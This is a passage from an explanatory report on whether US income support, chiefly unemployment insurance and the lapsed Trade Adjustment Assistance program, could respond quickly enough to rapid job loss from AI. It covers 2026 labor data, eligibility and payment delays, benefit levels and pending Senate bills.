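# Income support fast enough for rapid job loss from AI

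## Job loss from AI so far, and how income support is meant to work

Income support is money that a government pays to people whose earnings have stopped or fallen. In the United States, the main program for people who lose a job is unemployment insurance (UI), which the federal government and the states run together. UI, which dates from the 1930s, replaces part of a worker's wages for a limited time if they lost their job through no fault of their own. The research organization Equitable Growth, in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that UI was designed for recessions and ordinary spells between jobs, not for a lasting change in the kinds of work available.

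Artificial intelligence could bring that kind of change. If software takes over much of the work of an occupation, employers no longer need the people who did it, however well they performed. This is called displacement. The old jobs may not return, and if the change comes quickly, many people could need money in the same few weeks. Whether they get it in time depends on which wage records an agency holds, what a claimant has to prove, and whether a legislature must pass a law first.

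### The labor market at the end of 2026

Nothing close to mass job loss has happened yet. The US unemployment rate was 4 percent in November 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *US hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics had put it at 4.4 percent in December 2025. New claims for UI, one of the earliest official signs of layoffs, fell to 181,000 in the last full week of November, the lowest since May 1969 (ABC News, 2026, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*). Seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving, so that week alone is weak evidence. But weekly claims had not passed 230,000 all year, and the four-week average was 194,000.

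Claims could also be low because people who lose work are not claiming benefits. Equitable Growth cites an analysis of 2026 data in which claims did not rise when unemployment did, which researchers attribute to differences in state rules. The unemployment rate avoids this problem because it comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that does not ask about benefits, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in *The Employment Situation* (2026). But people who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed, which is partly why the rate fell in November. In October, 7.1 million people were officially unemployed, and another 6.0 million outside the labor force wanted a job.

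Job growth looks weaker. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The Bureau treats a monthly change smaller than about 122,000 as statistically insignificant, so this loss is hard to tell from a modest gain. The breakdown by industry also doesn't suggest that AI is the cause. Hotels, restaurants and bars lost more than 26,000 jobs and government agencies lost 12,000, while professional and business services, which include law, accounting, consulting and computer services, had added 269,000 jobs in the year to October. But the information industry, which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications, lost about 33,000 jobs from August to October.

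Employers' announcements are the most direct evidence on job loss from AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help departing staff find work, tallies the job cuts that US-based employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 692,510 cuts from January to November, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier. Technology companies announced 178,450 of these, more than any other industry and 16 percent more than a year earlier. Employers attributed 142,393 of the year's cuts, or 21 percent, to AI, according to a summary of the same tally by the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026), in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*.

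The monthly figures vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, more than sixteen times the October number. Technology firms such as Block, Snap and Atlassian had dominated these cuts earlier in the year. In November, consumer products makers and insurers were citing AI too, the firm's Andy Challenger said in *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

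These numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. In eleven months, employers blamed AI for fewer job cuts than there were new UI claims in the quiet week at the end of November. The cuts are also plans, some of which will take years, and employers supply the reasons themselves. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), an October article in the trade publication Human Resources Director, says that labor data did not support the attribution. Equitable Growth likewise notes that employers cite AI whether or not evidence supports them. A company risks little by naming AI, and shareholders may prefer that explanation to weak sales. The tally could also be too low, since a company that leaves posts empty has no cuts to announce.

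Those empty posts would hurt young workers most, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. 中财网 mentions research in which early-career employees were more affected than others. Equitable Growth notes that young graduates are finding it harder to get work, but adds that no conclusive research yet shows what AI is doing to entry-level employment. ABC News instead attributes the weak hiring of 2025 to high interest rates and unpredictable trade policy, and describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market in which few people lose jobs and few find them. A hiring slump from any cause is hardest on people looking for work, including those seeking a first job. The number of unemployed people looking for a first job was 702,000 in August, 818,000 in September and 778,000 in October, which shows no clear trend.

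### Three routes to a lower income

Layoffs are the most visible route. Of the 7.1 million people unemployed in October, about 3.2 million had lost a job or come to the end of a temporary one. UI exists for people like these, but it is still unclear how well it will serve them when AI is the cause. The California Policy Lab, in *AI and the Future of Work*, has begun to study whether workers in AI-exposed jobs claim UI as often as others, stay on it as long, and need training as well, but it has no results yet. One of its concerns is cost, because demand on the system could be greater than the number of layoffs alone suggests if AI displaces well-educated, well-paid people and they claim at higher rates than the average worker.

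Reduced hiring is harder to see than layoffs. An employer that adopts AI may keep all its staff and stop replacing those who leave. No one files a claim, and the people who lose income are those who would have been hired. Many of them have no recent wages on record, so UI pays them nothing. Some will stop looking for work, which may lower the unemployment rate even as their prospects get worse.

The last route is lower pay in the next job. A displaced bookkeeper who finds work in a shop counts as employed, and her UI stops, though she may earn much less than she did. Fewer hours can also reduce earnings. In October, 4.8 million people worked part time because their employer had cut their hours or because they could not find full-time work, 339,000 more than in September. Equitable Growth warns that people with similar skills could lose work in several industries at once and then compete for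 the same openings. That would lengthen their search and probably lower the pay they could ask for.

### Why the speed of the change matters

The same number of job losses can cause little hardship or a great deal, depending on how quickly they happen. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain why in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* If demand for a skill falls gradually, some workers who have it retire and newcomers choose other fields, so employers need to dismiss fewer people. If demand drops sharply, many workers lose their jobs and must look for new ones.

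In a hypothetical occupation of 100,000 people, 8,000 leave each year through retirement or a change of career, and AI makes 40,000 of the jobs unnecessary. If the cuts are spread evenly over five years, employers can make them by not replacing the people who leave. If the cuts all happen in one year, only 8,000 can be made that way, and employers lay off the other 32,000 people.

Slow job loss also hurts people who would have entered the occupation, since they must find another field without unemployment insurance. Still, a twenty-year-old can change plans more easily than a fifty-year-old with a mortgage and a specialized skill, and not everyone has to change in the same month. Dynan and colleagues' fiscal scenarios for AI assume a moderate pace of job loss; they say that faster change would be more disruptive and would raise public pressure for a response. They also allow that AI may have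 only small effects on employment, whether because of public resistance or because its gains offset a slowdown elsewhere in the economy. Fast job loss is harder for income support to handle. Most American households have little savings, as Equitable Growth points out, so help that comes three months late may arrive after they have missed rent.

### The families of support

Under social insurance, workers or their employers pay in while the workers are earning, which gives the workers a right to benefits when their wages stop. UI is the American example. States collect payroll taxes from employers and pay benefits based on the claimant's past earnings. Claimants don't have to prove that they are poor, so UI suits a salaried employee with some savings and a working spouse. It works poorly for freelancers, gig workers and the self-employed, who typically have no employer paying the tax, and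 for anyone whose work history is too short.

Cause-tested aid pays only people who lost work for a named reason. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962, served people who lost jobs because of trade, but it has been closed to workers laid off after June 2022. A decent argument for such programs is that if the whole country gains from imports, or from AI, it can afford to support the people who lose their jobs as a result more generously than ordinary UI would. But the cause can be hard to prove. If an insurer buys claims-processing software in the spring, loses customers in the summer and dismisses 500 clerks in the autumn, someone has to decide whether AI caused the layoffs while the clerks wait for the answer.

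Means-tested aid goes to people whose income, and sometimes savings, fall below a limit. Examples include the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps poor households buy food, and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which pays cash. This aid requires no work record, so it can reach a graduate who has never had a job. It can also support people whose UI has run out. Equitable Growth cites research finding that, in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, households that exhausted UI suffered steep falls in income and spending unless they moved on to programs like these. But a family that had a comfortable income until last month, or has saved for a house, may be over the limit and get nothing.

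Universal payments go to everyone, or every adult, whatever their income, work history or reason for needing money. They would reach everyone the other families of income support miss, including the bookkeeper in the shop. The objection is their cost. In October there were about 276 million civilians aged 16 and over living outside institutions, or 39 for each unemployed person. A single payment of $1,000 to all of them would cost about $276 billion, compared with $7 billion for the unemployed alone.

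An automatic stabilizer is a tax or benefit that, without a new law, leaves people with more money than they would otherwise have when incomes or employment fall. UI is one, because spending on it rises as more laid-off workers claim it. Income tax is another, because people whose pay drops owe less. Households that keep some income go on buying groceries, which protects the jobs of the people who sell them. Means-tested aid is also a stabilizer if its budget can grow with the number of people who qualify. A universal payment of fixed size puts a floor under everyone's income, but it isn't a stabilizer in this strict sense because total spending is the same in a boom as in a slump.

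### Four kinds of delay

Detection delay is the time between job losses and when official data or rules register them. The household survey covers the week containing the 12th of the month, and its results come out the following month. A person who lost a job on Monday, October 19, 2026 had worked during October's survey week, so the survey counted them as employed. Their unemployment could first show up in the November figures, which the government published on December 4, 46 days after the layoff. Early figures are also provisional, and the same release cut 78,000 jobs from the payroll figures for September and October.

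Legislative delay is the time lawmakers take to create or extend a program. Equitable Growth counts nine times that Congress has temporarily expanded UI in response to recessions or crises, most recently in the pandemic. Each time, the extra help had to wait for a bill. Extended Benefits (EB), a permanent program dating from 1970, is meant to add weeks of UI in states with high unemployment, but Equitable Growth judges that flawed rules for activating it have kept its role very limited.

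Eligibility delay is the time before a person meets a program's rules. A graduate who starts a first job in June and loses it in September may well not qualify, because states generally require earnings spread over a long enough part of a twelve-month record. Without another job, the graduate cannot earn the wages needed to qualify, so the delay may never end.

Payment delay is the time between filing a valid claim and receiving the first payment. A worker might file the morning after a layoff, meet every requirement, and still wait while the state agency checks with the former employer why the job ended. The wait grows when many people file at once. If an office can decide 1,000 claims a week and receives 5,000 in one day, the last claimants wait five weeks even if nothing is wrong with their paperwork.

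The delay that matters most depends on the form of support. Ordinary UI needs no new law or official statistic, because claimants report their own job losses, but it is prone to delays in deciding eligibility and making payments. A universal payment created during a crisis would have almost no eligibility delay, but everyone would have to wait for Congress to pass the law. Lawmakers can avoid that wait by legislating a trigger in advance, meaning a statistical threshold, such as an unemployment rate, at which extra support starts automatically. This brings back the detection delay, because support cannot start until the statistic crosses the threshold.

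## Unemployment insurance: earnings records, claims and the first payment

Ordinary UI needs no new law, so its speed depends on what happens to each claim. Suppose a graduate starts her first job on July 1, 2026, at $1,000 a week. In early March 2027 her employer hands her team's work to an AI system and lays her off. On Monday, March 8, she files a claim with her state's unemployment agency, probably online. If she gets stuck on the form, she may struggle to get help. Rock (2025) reports in *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’*, an article for the news site New York Focus, that New Yorkers can find it nearly impossible to get anyone on the phone.

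Before the agency can pay a claimant, it has to establish that she earned enough in the qualifying months and lost her job through no fault of her own.

### The wage check

Employers report each worker's pay to the state every quarter, so the agency can look up the graduate's wages without asking her for payslips. It uses only the wages from a base period, which is usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters before the worker applied. This definition comes from *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Monetary Eligibility Definitions* by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights.

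On March 8, 2027, the last five completed quarters run from October 2025 to December 2026. The standard rule drops the most recent quarter, so her base period ends in September 2026. She had no job for the first nine months of that period, so only three of the eight months she has worked count.

Some states have a fallback called the alternative base period. If a worker doesn't qualify under the standard rule, the state checks the last four completed quarters instead, according to *Monetary Entitlement*, a Labor Department guide to state laws. That period includes the graduate's wages from October to December.

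| Quarter | Her wages | Standard base period | Alternative base period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2025 | none | included | left out |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | none | included | included |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | none | included | included |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $13,000 | included | included |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | $13,000 | left out | included |
| Jan–Mar 2027 | about $9,000 | left out | left out |

Her 2027 wages fall outside both periods. (NELP's definition allows for states whose alternative period reaches into the quarter of the claim, but under the usual rules those wages do nothing for her.)

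Whether one quarter is enough depends on where she lives. About twenty states and territories, including Texas, Florida, Ohio and Michigan, explicitly require wages in at least two quarters, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026). New York effectively does too, because a claimant's total wages must be at least one and a half times those of her best quarter. Washington requires 680 hours of work, which is about 17 weeks at full time, and a quarter has only 13 weeks. In all these places she would not qualify under the standard base period but would have enough wages under the alternative period, where a state has one. California requires only $1,300 in a single quarter, so her summer wages alone would meet the requirement.

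She could also wait and file on or after April 1, when the standard base period moves forward to cover all of 2026 and she has two quarters of wages without any special rule. Under the Texas formula she would then get $520 a week for about thirteen weeks, compared with nothing if she files in March. An applicant rejected in March may not realize that the same claim would succeed three weeks later.

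The base period is a problem mainly for people in their first year of work, or their first year back after a long absence. A claims clerk with ten years of steady pay has wages in every quarter under either rule.

### Why the job ended

The agency also asks the employer why the worker left. For this test, it is enough that the employer no longer had work for her. Nobody needs to show that AI was responsible, which is an advantage of UI over cause-tested aid.

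Employers have a reason to contest claims, because in most states a company's unemployment tax goes up when its former workers collect benefits. Columbia University professor Alexander Hertel-Fernandez told Fortune that a quarter of applicants say their employer tried to contest their claim (Munis 2026, *AI layoffs are coming*). A company that announces 500 job cuts will find it hard to argue that it fired all 500 people for misconduct. Disputes seem more likely when a company cuts jobs one at a time, or when people quit because they expect to be laid off, since states generally don't pay benefits to people who quit.

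If something in a claim looks doubtful, staff may have to examine it by hand, as they do in North Carolina, according to the state auditor. The Labor Department's *UI PERFORMS Core Measures* sets a target for states to decide 80 percent of these cases within 21 days of spotting the problem.

Some states, including North Carolina, then impose a waiting week, a first week of unemployment for which an eligible worker gets no money. A worker who finds a job before using up her benefits never gets that week's payment.

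Severance pay can lengthen the wait for a first payment. States differ in whether they treat it as wages for the weeks after the layoff. Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill 214* (2026) shows that the state's definition of remuneration includes "dismissal pay" along with bonuses and vacation pay, but that definition alone doesn't settle when benefits start. Where a state assigns severance to later weeks, an office worker who leaves with twelve weeks' pay could wait three months for a first benefit. She has money in the meantime, so this delay is much less harmful than a delay for someone with none.

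While the agency works on the claim, the graduate has to certify every week that she is still out of work and looking for a job. Michigan has required at least three separate work searches a week since July 19, 2026, according to the State of Michigan's *Updates to the MES Act are now in effect*. She must also report any earnings. States ignore earnings up to a limit, which is $40 a week in Mississippi and half the weekly benefit in Illinois, and reduce the benefit for anything above it.

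### How long the first payment takes

Federal rules require states to make at least 87 percent of first payments on time. The deadline is 14 days after the end of the first week for which benefits are due in states that have a waiting week, and 21 days after it in states that don't. Both deadlines fall on the same date, which is April 3 if the graduate's benefit weeks end on Saturdays. A state can therefore pay her 26 days after she filed, and two days after her April rent was due, and still meet the standard.

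Many states do worse. New York paid 64 percent of eligible claimants on time in the first half of 2025, and only six states were slower, Rock found. Massachusetts made just 49 percent of its first payments within 35 days in October 2025 and nearly 74 percent in December, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Despite improvement, Mass. unemployment system remains one of the worst*. The federal deadline is two weeks shorter, so the share paid by then must have been lower. Michigan's agency reports 89 percent within 21 days, in figures that Michigan Business Network published. The national average for 2025 was about 83 percent, an analyst told Delaware legislators. That figure comes from an automated summary of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Delaware labor officials say backlog fell to about 1,999*, and is best treated as approximate.

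These results come from quiet years. New claims nationally ran between 200,000 and 250,000 a week in the year to March 2026, a tiny fraction of the load that caused timeliness to collapse in 2020. If New York pays a third of its claimants late when so few people are applying, there is little reason to expect it to cope with a sudden wave of layoffs. The U.S. Department of Labor expects states that miss its targets to file corrective action plans (*UIPL 14-25*), but these don't help people who are already waiting.

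Agencies need to pay accurately as well as quickly. Michigan beats the target for prompt payment, but its improper payment rate, which covers both overpayments and underpayments, is 21 percent against a federal limit of 10 percent. The two figures may be unrelated, but an agency that checks less can generally pay sooner, and claimants who are overpaid may have to return the money.

### What the benefit is worth

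The weekly benefit is usually a fraction of the worker's earnings in their best quarter, up to a maximum that each state sets. In January 2026 the basic maximum ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida and Arkansas stop at 12, and Massachusetts can pay for up to 30. In a few states, including Florida, the number of weeks also depends on the state's unemployment rate. The most anyone can collect from a regular claim is $3,300 under Florida's current limit and $29,952 in Washington.

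For well-paid people, the size of the benefit depends almost entirely on the state's maximum. The table below applies five states' formulas to two workers with steady pay, one earning $1,000 a week and the other, perhaps a software developer or a corporate lawyer, earning $3,000 a week ($156,000 a year).

| State | Maximum weekly benefit | Most weeks | Share of $1,000 a week replaced | Share of $3,000 a week replaced |
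|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | $235 | 26 | 24% | 8% |
| Florida | $275 | 12 | 28% | 9% |
| California | $450 | 26 | 45% | 15% |
| New York | $869 | 26 | 50% | 29% |
| Washington | $1,152 | 26 | 50% | 38% |

A Californian developer who lost her job would go from about $13,000 a month before tax to $1,950 in unemployment benefits. If AI displaces many people like her, the benefit caps will protect state budgets from some of the cost that the California Policy Lab worries about, but they will also leave households with large mortgages very short of money. Such households often, but not always, have savings or severance pay.

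Estimates differ on the average replacement rate, meaning benefits as a percentage of previous wages. Perez (2025) puts it below 40 percent in *Unemployment insurance*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors more generous benefits. Hertel-Fernandez puts it at 30 percent or less in many states, compared with an original goal of 50 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026), which combines a Census Bureau survey with state laws, gives higher figures, from 42.6 percent in Louisiana to 67.1 percent in Hawaii. But its data cover 1996 to 2016, so they leave out the following decade, when wages could have outgrown the maximum benefit in any state that didn't raise it.

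The average benefit a state pays depends on both its rules and local wages. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average weekly benefit for total unemployment was $305 in Tennessee and $731 in Washington (U.S. Department of Labor, 2025).

### People who get nothing

In 2022 nearly 75 percent of unemployed people did not apply for UI, and only about 55 percent of those who applied received benefits, Munis reports from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey. These figures imply a recipiency rate, the share of unemployed people who receive UI, of about one in seven. Experts told Munis early in 2026 that the 75 percent figure was still accurate.

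That rate overstates how often UI fails the people it is for. Fewer than half of those unemployed in October 2026 had lost a job or finished a temporary one, so even a perfect system built on today's rules would leave most of the unemployed without benefits. The groups that it excludes are large:

- **New entrants and people returning to work**, who have too little in their wage record. About 1.2 million Americans earned a bachelor's degree in 2024, and another 1.2 million went from high school into the labor market, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*.
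- **Independent contractors and other self-employed people**, an estimated 16.5 million in 2025.
- **Part-time workers** who earned too little, or who want only part-time work in a state that insists on more.
- **Most people who quit.** There are exceptions for reasons such as harassment, and they vary by state.
- **People dismissed for misconduct**, immigrants without permission to work, and anyone who has used up their weeks.

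Others are eligible for benefits but don't apply. Among non-applicants in the 2022 survey, 55 percent believed they were ineligible, and 17 percent expected a new job soon. Another 10 percent gave reasons such as not needing the money, not knowing about UI, or trouble with the application. Some of those who thought they were ineligible were surely right, but the St. Louis Fed's estimates suggest that many eligible people miss out. In Texas, Florida, Virginia and eight other states, only 45 to 60 percent of eligible people collected benefits, compared with 74 to 88 percent in the best-performing states.

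Hertel-Fernandez found in research with NELP that people with more education and higher earnings are much more likely to apply for unemployment insurance. Union members are twice as likely to apply as other workers, partly because their union helps them through the process. The finding on education and earnings supports the California Policy Lab's suspicion that layoffs among professionals would produce more claims per job lost than layoffs usually do. It also makes the low share of unemployed people who received benefits in 2022 a poor guide to how many would claim if AI eliminated many office jobs.

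Program rules can greatly change the share of unemployed workers who receive UI. When Congress temporarily opened UI to the self-employed in 2020, that share rose to as much as 88 percent. In Florida it was only 25 percent, and Equitable Growth cites research that attributes the low rate to the short duration of the state's benefits. More than 20 percent of Florida's claimants used up their benefits that year, compared with 6 percent nationally.

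### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Two Democratic proposals in Congress would change most of these rules. Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet reintroduced the older one in 2025. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Bennet, *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), it would make every state use a base period, or an alternative one, that includes the most recently completed quarter. States would also have to accept anyone with $1,000 of wages in their best quarter and $1,500 over the whole base period. The graduate of 2026 would pass that test on her summer wages, without needing a second quarter.

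The bill would abolish the waiting week and require at least 26 weeks of benefits. Workers would get 75 percent of their average weekly pay in their highest-paid quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. In a state where that average is $1,500, the maximum would have to be at least $1,000. With a $1,000 maximum, a worker who earned $1,000 a week would get $750, and the developer who earned $3,000 would get $1,000, which is a third of her old pay but more than twice what California pays her now.

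States could refuse. But a state that did so would cost its employers a credit against their federal unemployment tax.

People outside UI would get a federally funded jobseeker allowance of $250 a week, usually for 26 weeks. Applicants would have to be looking for work, be at least 19 or have finished high school, and have an income below the ceiling for Social Security tax, which was $176,100 in 2025. They would need no work record, so a graduate who never found a first job could collect up to $6,500, and a freelance illustrator whose commissions had stopped could claim too. The allowance would also top up very low UI payments, such as those in Mississippi, where the current maximum is less than $250.

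Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the newer bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, as a draft on October 23, 2026, with Bennet, Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren as cosponsors. It builds on the 2025 proposal, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), but presents the changes as preparation for job losses from AI. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) keeps the 26 weeks, the 75 percent and the floor under state maximums. It also eliminates waiting weeks and creates a jobseeker allowance. States could count the newest quarter in the base period for everybody or only for workers who would otherwise fail to qualify.

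Even if Congress passed the draft quickly, states would have until January 1, 2028 to adopt the new base period and benefit levels, so the graduate who loses her job in March 2027 would probably still face the old rules. Quick passage is also unlikely. Blake (2026), in the Newsweek article *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, gives the bill little chance in a committee that Republicans control. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters would have to introduce it again.

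### Cost and the incentive to work

Higher benefits under regular UI would either raise payroll taxes or drain state funds. Perez says that most states already fail to meet federal standards for their reserves. Before the 2007–2009 recession, every state offered at least 26 weeks of benefits. Many later shortened them to save money, including Florida, which cut them to 12 weeks. Federal minimums would prevent such cuts, so a state with a weak fund would have to raise taxes instead.

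The federal government would pay for the jobseeker allowance. It would cost about $195 million a week if all 778,000 people looking for a first job in October 2026 qualified. Freelancers and people returning to work would add to that, and so might some of the people outside the labor force who want a job. People in that last group would have to start searching to collect the money, which is good for employment but makes the total hard to predict. In a separate bill, Wyden proposes to pay for help to workers by taxing data centers and ending some of their tax breaks.

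The current Congress has concentrated on improper payments, especially fraud in the pandemic programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. An allowance for people with no employer is vulnerable to improper payments because the state has no wage report to check a claim against.

Economists have long worried that UI discourages people from working. The St. Louis Fed notes that some people may search less or turn down offers if benefits are too high. Perez replies that extensive research finds longer benefits do not meaningfully discourage work, and that people who take more time find jobs that pay better or suit them more. He also cites evidence that when states cut the number of weeks available, fewer people received benefits and employment did not improve.

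Perez makes a stronger case for how long benefits should last than for how large they should be. A 75 percent replacement rate would be well above what most workers get today, and the 2025 bill would raise it to 100 percent during public health emergencies and other major disasters. Evidence that 26 weeks of benefits are no worse than 12 doesn't show that replacing a worker's whole wage is harmless.

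If AI has eliminated openings for bookkeepers, a bookkeeper who searches harder mostly gets a job that another bookkeeper would have taken, so generous benefits reduce total employment less than they would in a boom. But time to find a good match is also less useful to her if the job she is waiting for no longer exists. Six months of benefits help her most if she spends them preparing for different work.

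The 2026 draft includes a program called Transition Wages, which would support people who retrain after losing their jobs to technological change. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support, and also cites a Roll Call account in which it could last as long as two years. The program goes beyond ordinary UI and, unlike the rest of the system, would require an agency to decide whose job was lost to technology. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published two days before the draft, recommends strengthening regular UI and warns that a separate program for AI would face difficulties over eligibility and depend on Congress to keep renewing it.

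## Proving why a job was lost: the record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Transition Wages would pay people according to why they lost a job, as the American program Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did for sixty years. In the 1950s and 1960s, politicians and union leaders expected freer trade to make the country richer but some workers poorer. During his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy promised to help those workers, which helped him win the endorsement of the American Federation of Labor. Congress created TAA two years later as part of a bargain for lower tariffs. Leibenluft (2026) concludes in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that TAA failed to reach many of the people it was meant to help.

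### From petition to payment

Before workers could apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance, someone had to file a petition for a whole group of workers at a firm. Two of the workers could do this, or a company official, a union, a state official or the operator of a local job center. An investigator at the US Department of Labor then decided whether foreign trade had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2021 Annual Report* (2022) sets out the criteria. For a firm hurt by imports, the investigator had to find that its sales or production had fallen, that competing imports had risen, and that the rise had contributed importantly to both the decline and the layoffs. If the firm had moved work abroad, the move had to be an important cause of the layoffs. Workers at a supplier could also qualify, for example if a firm already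 in the program bought at least 20 percent of the supplier's output.

If the Department of Labor found that trade had contributed to the layoffs, it certified the group, but each worker still had to apply for benefits through a state agency (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Once their unemployment insurance ran out, most workers could get the program's weekly allowance only if they were in approved training. Under the 2015 rules, they had to enroll within 26 weeks of the layoff or the certification, whichever came later, or get a waiver.

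Trade Adjustment Assistance was generous by American standards. It covered training costs for up to three years, according to Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021). Before 2009, people in full-time training could receive up to 104 weeks of cash payments, plus 26 more if they needed remedial classes. Those figures come from *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, in which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues for ending the program. Older workers who took a lower-paid job could get wage insurance, which made up part of the lost pay.

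The 1974 law gave the Department 60 days to decide a petition, and Congress cut that to 40 days in 2002. The deadline covered only the decision, and workers also had to learn about the program, file, and then find a course. Leibenluft writes that months or years often passed between the layoff and the first help. Even some of the success stories in the Department's annual reports involved long waits. One woman in Kentucky lost her job in November 2021 and started a medical assistant course in May 2022. An Illinois man who lost his job at Chrysler in 2012 didn't finish his eight-month welding course until 2023.

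Whether 40 days is too long depends on what people live on in the meantime. Suppose a group of laid-off clerks in Florida takes a month to file a petition and the Department uses its full 40 days. After those 70 or so days, they would have only about two of their 12 weeks of UI left. Clerks in a state that pays 26 weeks would have about 16 weeks left. A cause test does much less damage when it decides who gets extra support after UI than when it delays the first payment.

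### How many people got through

For more than six years after the program began, the government approved none of the 26 applications that unions and workers filed. The law set a strict test, and the Tariff Commission applied it more strictly than the wording required. The first approvals came in November 1969. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and the Labor Department certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981.

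The approval rate for Trade Adjustment Assistance claims was 65 percent in the late 1970s, 81 percent in 1980, and below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Leibenluft attributes the drop to stricter treatment of claims under President Reagan, who wanted to end the program. The mix of cases may also have changed, but it is difficult to explain so steep a drop by what was happening to factories. Officials who dislike a program can shrink it by judging the causes of job loss more strictly. Far fewer workers applied afterwards, and one expert suspected that many thought the program no longer existed.

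In the year to September 2021, the Department certified 801 petitions covering an estimated 107,454 eligible workers, or about 134 per petition. If the 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026 came in groups of that size, they would generate about 1,060 petitions, plus any the Department rejected. An office the size of TAA's would therefore already be busy, even though AI job loss is small. A million displaced workers a year would mean about 7,500 petitions, each needing an investigation.

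Leibenluft compares the program's reach with the surge of Chinese imports in the early to mid-2000s, which eliminated as many as 2 million jobs by one estimate. From 2004 to 2006, an average of about 130,000 workers a year were eligible for TAA, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. The job-loss estimate covers several years, so it isn't directly comparable with these annual averages. But if the program had run at that pace for six years, about 780,000 workers would have been eligible and fewer than 300,000 would have started training. Some of them had lost work to imports from other countries, so at most 39 percent of the 2 million would have been eligible, and at most 15 percent would have started training.

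More than six in ten of the eligible workers therefore never started training, even though the government had already agreed that trade cost them their jobs. Some couldn't find a good course, and others didn't think one was worth their time. A year in a classroom costs workers the wages they could have earned, even in a lower-paid job. Some seem not to have known what they were entitled to. One Oregon worker whose timber mill closed in 2010 spent years in low-paid jobs before a job center told him he still had retraining benefits. He qualified as a nurse in 2023. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for his classes, and he covered his bills with scholarships and side jobs.

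The program's last long-term authorization, passed in 2015, reverted to narrower rules in July 2021 and expired a year later. The Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2023 Annual Report* says that investigators stopped work on July 1, 2022, including on pending petitions. People in groups certified before that date could still get help if they had lost their jobs by then. Department of Labor figures show that states enrolled 1,672 of them over the next fifteen months, and many had been out of their old jobs for years. The program had 6,886 participants in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), a government fact sheet.

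Petitions kept coming, and by April 2024 the Department had 669 that it could not process, covering an estimated 103,518 workers. It was storing them in case Congress revived the program. The lapse matters for AI because TAA had expanded beyond factory workers. Service workers first became eligible in 2009, and participants included programmers, accountants and call center operators.

### Whether the training paid off

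In the program's own data, about 77 percent of people who left it in 2023 found work within six months, and participants went on to earn 106.5 percent of their old pay. These figures don't show what the same people would have earned without TAA. The job-finding rate was 67 percent in 2021, and it more likely rose because the job market recovered from the pandemic than because the courses improved that much in two years.

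Studies that compared participants with other unemployed people were much less favorable. The research firm Mathematica reported in 1981 that TAA's services did little to offset workers' losses. Its study of participants from the late 1980s found that training did not substantially raise earnings in the first three years. The best-known evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), followed people for four years. By the end, participants had almost caught up with similar workers who had not taken part, and by some measures were slightly ahead, but they hadn't recovered the wages they gave up while training. Including the cost of government services, the evaluation estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, much of it lost earnings rather than government spending. The Heritage Foundation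 cited this result, along with three earlier studies, when it urged Congress to let TAA expire.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of that loss. People who enter TAA may have worse prospects than other unemployed workers in ways that surveys don't record, for instance if the only large employer in town has closed. Some of the four years fell in the Great Recession. The benefits of training also take time to appear. The average course lasted 443 days in 2021, so someone on a course that long would spend almost a third of a four-year study in class.

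Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided the comparison problem by using differences between Labor Department investigators. Some were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry, and the department assigned petitions to investigators almost at random. Hyman could therefore use 20 years of earnings records to compare workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones.

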